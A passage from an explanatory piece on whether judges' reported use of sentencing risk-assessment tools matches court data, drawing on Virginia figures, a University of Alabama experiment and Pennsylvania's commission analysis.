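The Virginia figures, from the 2016 fiscal year, are consistent with the survey, because even a judge who always considers the tool's recommendations can reject them. Individual judges gave alternative sentences to anywhere from 7% to 85% of their low-risk offenders, although judges with few cases can easily have extreme rates in a single year. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not compare each judge's answers with that judge's sentences.

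In the University of Alabama experiment, asking judges which message they valued would not have shown which one affected their decisions. The judges preferred risk categories to numbers, but their rulings didn't reflect that preference. Only 18% of the judges invited took part.

Pennsylvania is the only place where judges' accounts and court data clearly agree. The state commission's analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced, as expected if judges were ignoring it. However, the pandemic was disrupting courts at the time and could have hidden a small effect. A claim to ignore a tool is still easier to check than a claim to "consider" it, because almost any sentencing pattern is compatible with considering it.
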